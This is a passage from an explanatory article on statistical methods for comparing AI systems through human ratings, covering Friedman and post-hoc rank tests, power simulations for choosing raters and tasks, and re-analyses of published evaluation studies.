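The interval for the difference between GPT-5.2 and the best human excludes zero, and the paired *t*-test gives a p-value of 0.009, even though their separate intervals overlap between 52.3% and 54.3%. Overlap between separate intervals therefore does not rule out a significant difference.

Requiring that two systems' 95% confidence intervals not overlap is too strict a test for a difference between their averages. Suppose both averages have the same standard error, *s*. Each interval extends 1.96*s* on either side of its average, so the intervals stop overlapping only when the averages are 3.92*s* apart. If the two sets of scores are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × *s*, so a gap of 2.77*s* is enough for significance at the 0.05 threshold.

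Pairing further reduces the gap needed for significance. If the systems' scores on the same tasks have a correlation of 0.5, a gap of 1.96*s* is enough, half of what the overlap check requires. In the AI reviewers study, the interval widths imply a correlation of only about 0.2, so pairing helped a little, and the difference would probably have been significant without it.

If two systems' 95% bootstrap intervals over tasks do not overlap, the difference between the systems is significant, because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two separate standard errors. If the intervals overlap, the difference may still be significant, and readers need the interval for the paired difference to tell. They can't work it out from the two separate intervals because its width depends on the correlation between the systems' scores.

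## Friedman tests across several systems

The signed-rank test and the paired bootstrap compare two systems at a time. Studies of three or more systems often begin with a Friedman test, which Milton Friedman introduced in 1937. It ranks the systems within each task and checks whether their ranks differ by more than chance would explain.

### The calculation on eight tasks

In the running example, the best system on a task gets rank 1 and the worst gets rank 3. There are no ties.

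| System | Times first | Times second | Times third | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 1.25 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 2.00 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 6 | 22 | 2.75 |

If the systems were interchangeable, each would have an expected rank sum of 16. The Friedman statistic measures how far the actual sums are from that value. For *n* tasks, *k* systems and rank sums *R*ⱼ, it is

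$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12}{nk(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(R_j - \frac{n(k+1)}{2}\right)^2$$

The squared deviations are 36, 0 and 36, so the statistic is 12/96 × 72 = 9.0. Most software compares this with a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, which gives a p-value of 0.011.

The chi-squared distribution is only an approximation. Demšar's *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* gives a rule of thumb that it needs more than 10 data sets and more than five systems, and the running example has only eight tasks and three systems. An exact p-value is possible because, under the null hypothesis, every order of the systems is equally likely on every task. With *k* systems and *n* tasks, this makes (*k*!)ⁿ equally likely patterns of ranks, as Eisinga, Heskes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Exact p-values for pairwise comparison of Friedman rank sums*.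 Here there are 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, and 0.99% of them give a statistic of 9.0 or more, so the exact p-value is 0.0099.

Demšar prefers a correction by Iman and Davenport, who found the chi-squared version too conservative. It converts the statistic to

$$F = \frac{(n-1)\chi^2_F}{n(k-1)-\chi^2_F}$$

In the running example, the corrected statistic also happens to be 9.0, with 2 and 14 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is 0.003. That is about a third of the exact value, so the correction overshoots here. With so few tasks, the exact calculation is safest.

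Dividing the Friedman statistic by its largest possible value, *n*(*k* − 1), gives an effect size called Kendall's W. It runs from 0, when all the rank sums are equal, to 1, when the systems rank in the same order on every task. In the running example it is 9/16, or 0.56, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.5 between pairs of tasks. Researchers often use W to measure agreement between raters, but here it measures how consistent the systems' ranking is across tasks.

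### What a significant result establishes

A significant Friedman test is evidence that at least one system tends to get better ranks than another. It doesn't show which system that is or how many rating points it leads by. Like the signed-rank test over tasks, the Friedman test assumes that the tasks are independent and treats the raters as fixed.

The test also ignores how far apart the systems are within a task. A beats B by two points on task 7 and by a third of a point on task 1, but both tasks count equally because the order is A, B, C in each. A system can therefore have the best mean rank without having the best average rating. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical system with a 90% chance of losing slightly to its rival and a 10% chance of beating it by a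 lot. Many people would choose that system, but the rival would have a much better mean rank.

For ordinal ratings, ignoring distances can be an advantage. It is a smaller one for task means, which already depend on those distances.

### The cost in power

With two systems, the ranks on a task show only which system won, so the Friedman test becomes a sign test. For A and B alone, the statistic is 2.0 and the chi-squared p-value is 0.16. The exact p-value is 0.29, the same as for the sign test and much higher than the signed-rank test's 0.086. In *Beware the Friedman test!*, Baguley calls it an "impostor" because textbooks present it as the extension of the signed-rank test to more than two systems, when it extends the sign test.

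The usual alternative is a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares average scores after removing differences between tasks. Van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, worked out how the Friedman test compares with it in large samples. For normally distributed scores, the relative efficiency is 3*k*/(π(*k* + 1)):

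| Systems | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.87 |

With three systems, an analysis of variance on 72 tasks would have about the same power as a Friedman test on 100. Van Elteren and Noether thought the Friedman test probably lost less power with few tasks, since this was known to be true for two systems. There is some support for this. Getson found similar power for the two tests in simulations (*An investigation of the power efficiency of the Friedman Nonparametric ANOVA test*). Demšar reports that when Friedman applied both tests to 56 real problems, only six were significant at the 0.05 threshold on one test but not the other. In four of those six, only the Friedman test was significant.

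*Using Weighted Rankings in the Analysis of Complete Blocks* (Quade, 1979) proposed a test that recovers some of the information the Friedman test loses. The Quade test ranks the tasks by the spread of their scores and gives more weight to those with a wide spread, where the order of the systems is less likely to be due to chance. In Quade's example, with three treatments and seven blocks, the exact p-value is 0.051 for the Friedman test and 0.005 for the weighted test. The treatment that usually scored lowest scored highest in the block with the smallest spread, which gets the least weight in the Quade test.

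Quade's method assumes that, apart from differences in difficulty, scores are equally variable on every task. On a creative writing prompt, a wide spread may only mean that the ratings are noisy, and Quade warns that such tasks should perhaps get less weight. Syiem and Velloso also object to using the test on ordinal data because it subtracts scores, as does the signed-rank test, which they object to for the same reason.

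### Comparing pairs by their mean ranks

Researchers usually want to know which systems differ. The Nemenyi test calls two systems different if their mean ranks are at least a critical difference apart:

$$CD = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6n}}$$

The value of *q* accounts for comparing every pair, and for three systems at the 0.05 threshold it is 2.343. With eight tasks, the critical difference is 2.343 × 0.5 = 1.17. A and C are 1.50 apart, so they differ significantly. A and B are 0.75 apart, as are B and C, so neither difference is significant.

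Eisinga and colleagues' exact method leads to the same conclusions. The p-value is 0.0023 for A against C and 0.17 for each of the other two pairs. A Bonferroni correction for three tests raises these to 0.007 and 0.52.

The Friedman test can also be significant when no pairwise difference is. Demšar compared four versions of a decision-tree program on 14 data sets and found a significant overall difference, but the average ranks of the best and worst versions were only 1.18 apart, less than the critical difference of 1.25. Demšar saw this in only a few of about a thousand experiments and says the only valid conclusion is that some of the systems differ.

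### Why the other systems affect the result

A more serious problem with mean-rank comparisons is that whether A differs significantly from B can depend on which other systems are in the study. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) explains this in detail. If the running example had only A and B, their mean ranks would be 1.25 and 1.75, a gap of 0.5. Adding C widens the gap to 0.75, because C ranks between them on tasks 3 and 6.

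A researcher could create a significant difference in this way, even by accident. Suppose the study also included three weaker versions of A, which tied with A on task 1 and scored just below it on every other task. They would rank between A and B on most of the tasks that A won, but below both on the tasks that B won. The mean ranks of A and B would then differ by 2.81, more than the critical difference of 2.67 for six systems, so A would be significantly better than B even though neither system's ratings had changed. This is a realistic risk because papers often test a new system alongside reduced versions of it.

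In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, system A beats system B by 30 percentage points on ten data sets and loses by 30 points on another ten. The signed-rank test correctly gives a p-value of 1. With three other systems in the comparison, the mean-rank test shows a significant difference between A and B.

Including other systems can also hide a real difference between two systems. Benavoli and colleagues simulated two systems whose average scores were 1.5 standard deviations apart, along with three much better systems, on 20 data sets. A sign test on the first two had a power of 0.94, but the mean-rank test had a power of only 0.046, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. The three better systems never ranked between the other two, so they did not change the gap in mean rank. But the test calculates the variance of that gap as if all five systems were interchangeable,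 which made the variance five times as large as it would be for the two systems alone.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same instability in real data on seven classifiers. They compared two of them within every group of four that included both, and the difference was significant in seven of the ten groups. The signed-rank test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time. They recommend following a Friedman test with signed-rank tests, or with sign tests if the differences are too skewed, and correcting for the number of pairs. Researchers in human-computer interaction seem to use the Nemenyi test rarely. Syiem and Velloso counted only two uses among 309 pairwise comparisons.

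In the running example, A beats C on every task, so the signed-rank p-value is 0.0078 however large or small the margins are, or 0.023 after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. The p-value for A against B is 0.086 regardless of how many other systems the study includes.

Signed-rank tests do not completely remove the influence of other systems, because corrections for multiple testing depend on the whole set of tests. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues compared time-series classifiers on 108 data sets, using signed-rank tests with Holm's procedure, a stepwise version of the Bonferroni correction. When they replaced one weak classifier with another, the difference between two stronger ones went from not significant to significant. If a paper gives the uncorrected p-values, readers can judge a pair without this influence, since those values depend only on the two systems being compared.

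### The Friedman test as a gatekeeper

Some researchers treat a significant overall test as permission to run pairwise tests without correction. For three systems and one dimension, they are right. Frane (2019), in *Some clarifications regarding power and Type I error control for pairwise comparisons*, explains why by going through the possible cases:

- If all three systems are equal, any significant pair is a false positive. But the researcher tests pairs only after a significant overall test, which happens 5% of the time.
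- If two are equal and the third differs, only one comparison can produce a false positive, and its own error rate is 5%.
- If all three differ, no false positive is possible.

Frane's simulations used analysis of variance and *t*-tests on separate groups, but the same logic applies to a Friedman test followed by signed-rank tests if two conditions hold. First, systems that count as equal must be fully interchangeable, because a signed-rank test can produce too many false positives when two systems share only the same average. Second, each follow-up test must depend only on the two systems it compares. A researcher could then accept the result for A against C in the running example at its uncorrected p-value of 0.0078.

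The protection fails with four systems. Suppose A, B and C are equal and D is much worse. The overall test will almost certainly be significant because of D, and the researcher will then make three uncorrected comparisons among equal systems. With normally distributed averages, these will produce at least one false positive about 12% of the time. UQ Pressbooks' *Multiple Comparisons* cites a 1986 result by Hayter that the error rate can reach about 29% with six groups, which is lower than with no overall test but far above 5%.

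Testing several dimensions separately raises the chance of a false positive, even with only three systems. *See Before You Code* uses seven dimensions. If the systems were equal and the dimensions independent, seven separate Friedman tests would produce at least one false positive 30% of the time. Ratings on different dimensions are usually positively correlated, which lowers this figure, but using a Friedman test as a gatekeeper on each dimension does not control the error rate across all of them.

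Hayter also devised a fix for analysis of variance. According to the CBU statistics Wiki, each pair must pass a stricter threshold even after a significant overall test, but this threshold is slightly less strict than the one needed without the overall test. Applying a Bonferroni or Holm correction to all the pairwise tests is simpler and controls the error rate with or without a Friedman test.

### Ranking by participant instead of by task

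A Friedman test can also rank the systems within each participant. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BEAT*, did this to evaluate a system that edits films into trailers set to music. They compared it with five other methods on two films, *300: Rise of an Empire* and *The Hobbit: The Desolation of Smaug*. Every participant rated all 12 generated trailers from 1 to 5 on rhythm, engagement, relevance to the film and overall quality. The trailers were not labelled with system names, and their order differed between the two films.

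The researchers averaged each participant's two scores for a method before testing, which removed film as a variable. They ran a Friedman test across the six methods, then used signed-rank tests with Holm's correction to compare BEAT with each of the other five on each dimension. They did not need to compare those five with each other, so they avoided correcting for all 15 pairs. With six methods, they were right not to rely on the Friedman test alone.

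The evaluation of BEAT first analysed 12 participants, then added 14 more. In the full panel of 26, BEAT scored significantly higher than all five rivals on rhythm and engagement, and higher than four of them on overall quality. On relevance, it beat two rivals but lost to a method called SSMP. The first panel had shown no significant advantage on relevance. The full panel includes the first 12 participants, so it is not an independent replication. If researchers decide whether to add participants after seeing their first p-values, the chance of a false positive also rises.

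Ranking by participant treats the viewers as random and the films as fixed. The test can support a conclusion about how similar viewers would rate these 12 trailers, but not about trailers for other films. With the variances used earlier to illustrate rater averaging, the extra participants do little to support a conclusion about new films:

| Participants | Standard error for new viewers, same two films | Standard error for new viewers and new films |
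|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| 26 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Even with unlimited participants, the second standard error would be 0.55. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of films limits how far the results generalise.

Ranking by film would not fix the study, because a signed-rank test on two films can't give a p-value below 0.5. A Friedman test over the films could be significant, since the six methods would fall in the same order on both films only once in 720 times by chance. But it could not show that BEAT was better than any particular rival.

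## Simulations of how many tasks and raters are needed

A study's power depends on the number of tasks and raters, the variation in the ratings and the true difference between the systems. Researchers can estimate power before collecting data by simulating the study. They choose a true difference, generate artificial ratings with realistic variation, run the planned test, and repeat the last two steps hundreds or thousands of times. The estimated power is the share of simulated studies with a significant result in the right direction.

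For simple designs, a formula gives nearly the same answer as a simulation. With eight tasks, three raters and the variances from the earlier rater-averaging example, the standard error of the difference was 0.44. Even if the analyst knew this standard error exactly, a true difference of half a point would be significant only about 21% of the time.

### The power of a typical rating study

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues simulated rating studies like those at EMNLP 2019, a language-processing conference. They found 86 papers there with relevant human evaluations, covering 97 experiments. Of these experiments, 51 used rating scales and 38 compared outputs directly. Among the rating-scale experiments, 69% used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item, much like the more recent papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed.

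To make the simulated ratings realistic, Card and colleagues fitted mixed models to several large data sets, with all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their model lets the difference between the systems vary by rater and by task, and every rater scores every item. The model fits suggested two settings, which differ mainly in how much raters vary:

| Standard deviation | Low variance | High variance |
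|---|---|---|
| Difference between systems, across raters | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Difference between systems, across tasks | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Noise in a single rating | 0.16 | 0.26 |

The simulations ran 200 experiments for each combination of variance, true difference, number of raters and number of tasks, and analysed each experiment with a mixed model. In the high-variance setting, which most of the real data sets resembled, three raters and 100 tasks gave adequate power only for true differences of at least 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Even with low variance, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on that scale took ten or more ratings per task for 100 tasks.

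Adding tasks would not have helped much, according to the variance formula for a crossed design. With high variance, three raters and 100 tasks, about 86% of the error variance comes from differences in raters' preferences between the systems. For a true difference of 0.4 points, the formula gives a power of 31%, which unlimited tasks would raise only to 35%.

The actual power of three-rater studies is probably even lower. Card and colleagues called a difference significant if it was more than 1.96 times its estimated standard error, but three raters give a poor estimate of that error. If nearly all the error came from differences between the three raters, the difference between two equally good systems would exceed this threshold about 19% of the time. A test that kept false positives at 5% would need a much higher threshold, so it would miss more real differences.

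### Ordinal and linear models compared

Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, criticised this use of the 1.96 threshold. They also objected that the simulated ratings were continuous instead of points on a scale, and that every rater saw every item. They called designs where every rater sees every item rare, although van der Lee and colleagues found them in most papers that gave enough detail.

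Howcroft and Rieser simulated ratings with an ordered probit model whose variances they estimated from real evaluations of generated text. Each simulated participant rated 25 items and never saw the same item from both systems. They varied the number of items per system (50, 100 or 500), the number of ratings per text (three or ten) and the true difference between the systems (from a quarter of the average distance between cutpoints to the full distance). They ran 100 experiments for each combination and analysed each experiment with an ordinal mixed model and an ordinary linear one.

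The ordinal model had more power than the linear model in every setting, and its advantage was largest when the variance was high or the true difference was small. With 50 items, it had about as much power as the linear model with 100. In the real data, nine of the 12 estimated differences between systems were below 0.46 standard deviations of opinion, or about three quarters of the distance between cutpoints. With 100 items and three ratings per text, only the ordinal model could detect a difference of that size with 80% power, except when the variance was low.

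These results probably overstate the ordinal model's advantage in practice. The data were simulated from the same kind of model, so its assumptions were correct by design. Howcroft and Rieser do not report how often each model gave a false positive. They corrected the linear model's p-values for the limited number of participants and items but describe no such correction for the ordinal model, so some of its extra power may come from a looser test. With 100 experiments per setting, each estimate of power has a standard error of up to five percentage points. They did not simulate signed-rank tests on task means, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much power those tests lose.

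### Dividing a budget when human labels are the standard

Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology have used simulations to study how to divide a fixed number of ratings between items and raters. The simulations compare two systems by how well each agrees with human labels. For example, two programs might judge whether online comments are toxic, and the better program is the one that agrees more with people's labels for the same comments. Most studies of generative AI instead ask people to score each system's own outputs, and the system with the higher average does better.

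In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), Homan, Korn and colleagues simulated ratings using distributions fitted to seven data sets, including toxic comments, product reviews and abusive conversations with chatbots. Each item had its own average rating and spread. For each item, they drew equal numbers of responses for people, system A and system B. System A's responses came from the same distribution as the people's, so it imitated them perfectly. For system B, they shifted each item's average up or down by a random amount within a set limit.

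The main measure of success was the p-value for the difference between A and B in mean absolute error, which is the average distance between a system's mean response to an item and the mean human response. Homan and colleagues conclude that, even with 1,000 items, a significant difference under this metric requires at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 ratings in total, which is far more than most researchers collect.

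The minimum number of ratings needed varied greatly between data sets, however. When B's shifts were at most 0.1, it was 2,000 for toxic comments but 100,000 for tweets about Brexit. The best division of the 2,000 ratings was 100 ratings on each of 20 comments.

A simplified example shows why so many ratings per item can help. Suppose an item's true average rating is 3 for people and for A but 3.3 for B, and single responses vary with a standard deviation of 1. With one response from each source, A's rating differs from the human rating by 1.13 points on average and B's by 1.15, because noise accounts for nearly all of both errors. Averaging 100 responses from each source reduces the error to 0.11 points for A and 0.30 for B.

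As long as noise dominates, the strength of the evidence grows in proportion to the number of ratings per item but only with the square root of the number of items. With a fixed budget, collecting more ratings on fewer items therefore gives stronger evidence. Once the averages are precise enough to show B's errors clearly, further ratings of the same items add little evidence.

### Why the best split depends on the metric

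*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same group, covered categorical labels, such as "toxic" and "not toxic". In its model, each item has its own probability for every category. People and system A choose categories with those probabilities, while system B uses a mixture of those probabilities and random noise. The researchers fitted the model to five sets of labels, tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings with 1 to 500 ratings per item, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times.

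They compared several metrics. Accuracy is the share of items on which a system's most common answer matches the people's most common answer. Total variation instead measures the distance between all the shares, so it distinguishes an item that 90% of people call toxic from one that 60% do. When noise made up 30% of B's mixture, the smallest budgets that gave p-values of 0.05 or less were as follows:

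| Labels | Accuracy: total ratings | Accuracy: best number per item | Total variation: total ratings | Total variation: best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

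Accuracy usually works best with few ratings per item because a majority vote can hide the difference between the systems. Suppose 70% of people would call a comment toxic, and systems A and B would do so in 70% and 64% of their responses. With one human rating and one response from each system, A matches the human label 58% of the time and B about 56%. With hundreds of each, the majority answer is almost always "toxic" for the humans and both systems, so the systems tie. Total variation still captures the gap between 70% and 64%, but estimating those shares takes many responses.

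Pandita and colleagues also compared ways of dividing 2,500 ratings among items. A scored better than B on accuracy in 86% of simulations with one rating for each of 2,500 items, but in only 41% with 100 ratings for each of 25 items. On total variation, A scored better in 86% of simulations with 2,500 items and 82% with 25.

They conclude that researchers can account for human disagreement with 1,000 ratings or fewer, usually with more than ten per item. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* lists as a key point that reliable benchmarks need at least ten raters per example. The accuracy results do not support such a general rule, as the article explains further down.

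The advice also depends on using p-values to choose the split. When the researchers looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number of ratings per item for total variation was between one and eight in all five sets of labels. Some of the splits with the lowest p-values would also be unwise in practice because they cover so few items. 1,000 ratings at 120 per comment cover only eight comments, and 250 ratings at 240 per tweet cover a single tweet. This can work in a simulation where B has the same proportion of noise on every item, but a real system may do well on most kinds of input and badly on a few, and a handful of items would probably not include those few.

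The reason for the difference between metrics is less clear in the earlier study. Homan and colleagues write that counting the items on which A beats B works better with more items and fewer ratings per item. But in their appendix, 100 ratings per item gave the lowest p-value for this metric in six of the seven data sets when B's shifts were at most 0.1.

### Raters who label many items

Both simulations treat each rating as if it came from a new person. In most real data sets, the same people label many items, so one person's strictness affects many ratings. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters by resampling real ratings with and without keeping track of who gave them.

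One of their data sets, DICES, contains 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. To keep track of raters, the researchers drew conversations and people separately, as in Owen's two-way bootstrap. For comparison, they also drew a new set of raters for each conversation, which broke the link between one person's ratings of different conversations. In another data set, groups of raters each labelled a batch of 20 online comments. To preserve this grouping, the researchers drew whole batches first, then comments and raters within each batch.

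They built system A from a fresh draw of raters for the same items, and system B in the same way but with a fraction of its responses changed at random. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each setting. When they changed 20% of B's responses, a significant difference required these numbers of ratings:

| Data and metric | Raters not tracked | Raters tracked |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 25,000 | not reached with 50,000 |
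| DICES, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Toxic comments, accuracy | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic comments, mean absolute error | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Larger changes to B were easier to detect, but tracking raters still raised the p-values. When the researchers changed 30% of B's responses, tracking raters raised the p-value for accuracy on DICES with 5,000 ratings from 0.019 to 0.045. For toxic comments, the budget for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings. The best number of ratings per item often rose too, for example from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error on DICES.

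The exact budgets are uncertain because the researchers often had to draw more ratings per item than the data contained. Drawing 40 ratings from a small group repeats the same few opinions, so it can't show how 40 different people would have responded. When the researchers kept only five of the DICES raters, the p-values followed a pattern similar to that for toxic comments. The number of available raters may therefore explain some of the differences between the data sets.

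### Which results apply to ratings of outputs

Ignoring rater identity is just as harmful when people score systems' outputs. It is the same error as treating 24 pairs of ratings from three people as 24 independent observations. The simulation method can also be adapted to this kind of evaluation. Homan and colleagues suggest dropping the human labels and modelling the ratings that each system's outputs receive, though they did not run such a simulation.

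The advice to collect ten or more ratings per item does not apply to comparisons of average ratings. In Homan and colleagues' simulation, B's shifts are as likely to be up as down, so A and B have about the same average rating over many items. B is worse only because its responses are further from the human ones. When systems are compared by their averages, noise makes the difference between them less certain but does not obscure it by making both systems' errors large, so the reason for concentrating ratings on a few items no longer applies.

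The variance formula is a better guide. The table below applies it to the high-variance setting from Card and colleagues, with a true difference of 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Every design uses 300 ratings per system. All raters score the same number of tasks, and each rater scores both systems on every task they receive.

| Raters in total | Tasks | Ratings per output | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
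| 3 | 100 | 3 | 31% |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 55% |
| 30 | 10 | 30 | 47% |
| 30 | 100 | 3 | 87% |
| 30 | 300 | 1 | 91% |

These figures are calculated as if the standard error were known, which overstates power most for the design with three raters. The number of raters matters far more here than the number of ratings per output. With 30 raters, collecting 30 ratings per output instead of three cuts power from 87% to 47%, because the study then covers only ten tasks. One rating per output gives slightly more power than three but no way to measure agreement between raters, so three may be better.

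Real ratings also support using more tasks rather than more ratings per task. Riley and colleagues used their professional translation ratings to simulate studies with either one rating per translation or two ratings per translation on half as many documents. Rankings were consistently more stable with one rating, for both English to German and English to Chinese. The simulated studies all drew on the same pools of six or seven experts, so the result gives little evidence about how rankings would change with new raters. Riley and colleagues also had at most three ratings per translation, and they warn that their advice may not suit non-experts.

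More ratings per output help if the aim is to score individual outputs accurately. Riley and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Graham and colleagues, which found that crowdworkers' translation scores needed at least 15 ratings per item to correlate well with the true scores.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) used pairwise choices to measure how many raters are needed for a stable ranking of systems that generate speech in Indian languages. A ranking counted as stable if its correlation with the ranking from the full data was at least 0.95. This took about 200 raters for five systems but only about 100 for seven. Part of the difference may come from the measure. Swapping two neighbouring systems lowers the rank correlation to 0.90 with five systems but only to 0.96 with seven, so a ranking of seven can contain such an error and still meet the 0.95 threshold. The smaller samples were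 also part of the full data, which makes agreement more likely than it would be with a new study.

Simulating a study's own design lets researchers choose a sample size without borrowing numbers from a different problem. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (2026) simulated 300 pairwise evaluations at each sample size and counted how often they recovered the correct ranking. The rate was 87% with a sample of 60 and 92% with 80, so the study aimed for about 100. The paper calls this rate "power", but not in the usual sense, because a study can recover the correct ranking without finding any significant difference.

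### How small studies exaggerate differences

Studies with low power tend to exaggerate the differences they find significant. When the standard error is large, only a large observed difference can be significant, so a study of two systems that differ slightly will reach significance mainly when chance has made the difference look larger. Card and colleagues call the factor by which significant results exaggerate the true difference the Type-M (magnitude) error. A Type-S error is a significant result in the wrong direction.

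In the earlier scenario of three raters, 100 tasks, high variance and a true difference of 0.4 points, the standard error is 0.27 points, so an observed difference must exceed 0.54 points to be significant. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true difference by at least a third. On average, significant results show a difference of 0.71 points, or 1.8 times the true value. If 30 raters split the same work, still with three ratings per output, the average significant difference would be only 0.43 points.

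The average over all such studies, significant or not, would still be 0.4 points. The exaggeration comes from selection, as when journals publish only significant results or readers remember only those. Card and colleagues looked for signs of this in the 2019 papers by checking whether smaller studies reported larger differences. They found a slight tendency, but it was not significant (p = 0.32). Most of the studies were small, so there were few large ones to compare them with.

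Exaggerated results can also lead researchers to plan later studies that are too small. Someone who saw the average significant result in this example might design a follow-up to detect a difference of 0.71 points, when the true difference is 0.4. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power for a range of possible differences before collecting data. They advise against calculating a study's power from its own observed difference, because this gives no information beyond the study's p-value.

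## Ratings analysed again and studies run again

Simulated power depends on variances that researchers must choose or estimate. Real ratings allow more direct checks. Researchers can analyse one set of ratings with several units of analysis, or repeat a study with new raters to see whether the result holds.

### Eight systems and three raters

In their emoji study, Sadab and Sakhawat re-analysed their own benchmark, which used three raters, eight language models and 290 sentences. In their first analysis, smaller open models ranked above larger proprietary ones. They then checked how much that ranking depended on the three raters.

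They used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between the systems' averages by an error term. The ratio, *F*, should be close to 1 if the systems do not differ. With the residual as the error term, *F* is 18.62 (with 7 and 4,046 degrees of freedom) and the p-value is below 10⁻¹⁶. Using the system-by-rater interaction instead, which treats the raters as random, gives an *F* of 0.59 (with 7 and 14 degrees of freedom) and a p-value of 0.76.

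The paper's mean squares also give standard errors in rating points. Each system's average covers 290 × 3 = 870 ratings, so the standard error of the difference between two systems' averages is √(2*M*/870), where *M* is the mean square of the error term.

| Error term | Mean square | Standard error | Gap needed for significance at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.075 |
| System-by-rater interaction | 20.25 | 0.22 | 0.46 |

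The best and worst systems are 0.34 points apart, which is nearly nine standard errors if the standard error is computed from the residual, but only 1.6 if it is computed from the interaction. Sadab and Sakhawat treat the residual test as equivalent to a paired test over sentences. The paired test also includes the system-by-sentence interaction, but the difference hardly matters because the variance components in the paper imply a standard error of about 0.05 for the paired test.

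The gap between the two standard errors helps explain why 19 pairs of systems differed significantly when the sentence was the unit of analysis, but none did when the rater was. All three raters favoured the same system in only five of the 28 pairs, fewer than the seven expected if each rater had ranked the systems at random.

Sadab and Sakhawat stress that differences between raters' average scores account for 22.1% of the total sum of squares, compared with 0.7% for differences between systems. This comparison overstates the problem, because in a crossed design a rater's general severity cancels out when systems are compared. The system-by-rater interaction does not cancel out, and by the paper's mean squares it accounts for about 2.3% of the total, which is still more than three times the systems' share.

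### What the emoji study can and cannot show

A *t*-test on three raters has very little power, so the lack of significant differences between systems does not mean that the systems are equally good. For a typical pair in this study, the gap would have to reach about 0.93 points to be significant, nearly three times the gap between the best and worst systems. With the interaction as the error term, the 95% interval for the gap between best and worst runs from −0.12 to 0.80, so the ratings are compatible with both no difference and a large one.

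The ranking depends heavily on which raters are included. With all three, Gemma-3-27B comes first and Claude 3 Haiku third. Without the first rater, Claude 3 Haiku comes first. Without the second, Gemma-3-27B stays first. Without the third, Mistral Large comes first and Claude 3 Haiku last. The winner therefore changes in two of the three cases, not in all three as claimed in the paper's abstract.

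Sadab and Sakhawat also estimated how many raters a reliable ranking would need. They used a generalisability coefficient, the share of variance in the systems' averages that comes from real differences between systems. The study's coefficient is 0.34, and its variance components imply that adding any number of sentences would raise it only to about 0.35. Reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters, and 0.9 would take 70.

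These panel sizes are probably too small, because the calculation treats the whole observed spread between the systems' averages as real. When *F* is below 1, the averages differ by less than would be expected from the interaction alone, and the usual estimate of the real variance between systems is zero. If that estimate is right, no number of raters would be enough. The 27 is best read as the number of raters needed if the systems really differ as much as their observed averages do.

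The ranking may also reflect how many emojis each system used, since the prompt allowed between one and five. Gemma-3-27B averaged 4.95 emojis per sentence, while the lowest-rated system, Grok 4 Fast, averaged 2.58. Across the eight systems, the average number of emojis accounts for 78.7% of the variance in average ratings. In a mixed model, each extra emoji goes with a rating 0.16 points higher. Here too the raters differed, with an increase of 0.33 points for one and 0.09 for another, while the third showed no significant preference for longer outputs.

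To remove the effect of length, Sadab and Sakhawat compared two systems on a sentence only when both had used the same number of emojis. This left 2,599 comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash, sixth in the original ranking, had the highest win rate at 60%, and Grok 4 Fast rose from last to fourth. The new order is nearly unrelated to the old one (rank correlation 0.12), and Gemma-3-27B is still second, although the abstract says this comparison "reverses the leaderboard".

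The matched win rates are also flawed, because a system that usually produces two or three emojis is mostly matched with other systems that give short outputs, so Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma-3-27B faced different opponents. Extra emojis may also be a real advantage if they capture a mixed emotion better. Length plausibly explains the ranking, but the comparison does not establish whether favouring longer outputs is a bias.

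### Research ideas analysed three ways

A result is more likely to hold under a different unit of analysis when a study has many tasks and raters. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had 49 ideas in each group and 79 reviewers. They paid 49 natural language processing researchers to write one idea each on a topic such as factuality or coding. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet then produced an idea on the same topic as each human one.

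The agent ranked its own ideas, and the best-ranked ones formed one AI group. Because this ranking was imperfect, the paper's first author picked 49 ideas from the agent's output by hand to form a second. Seventeen ideas were in both groups. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and the reviewers scored them blind from 1 to 10 on five measures. Each idea received two to four reviews, and each reviewer wrote two to seven.

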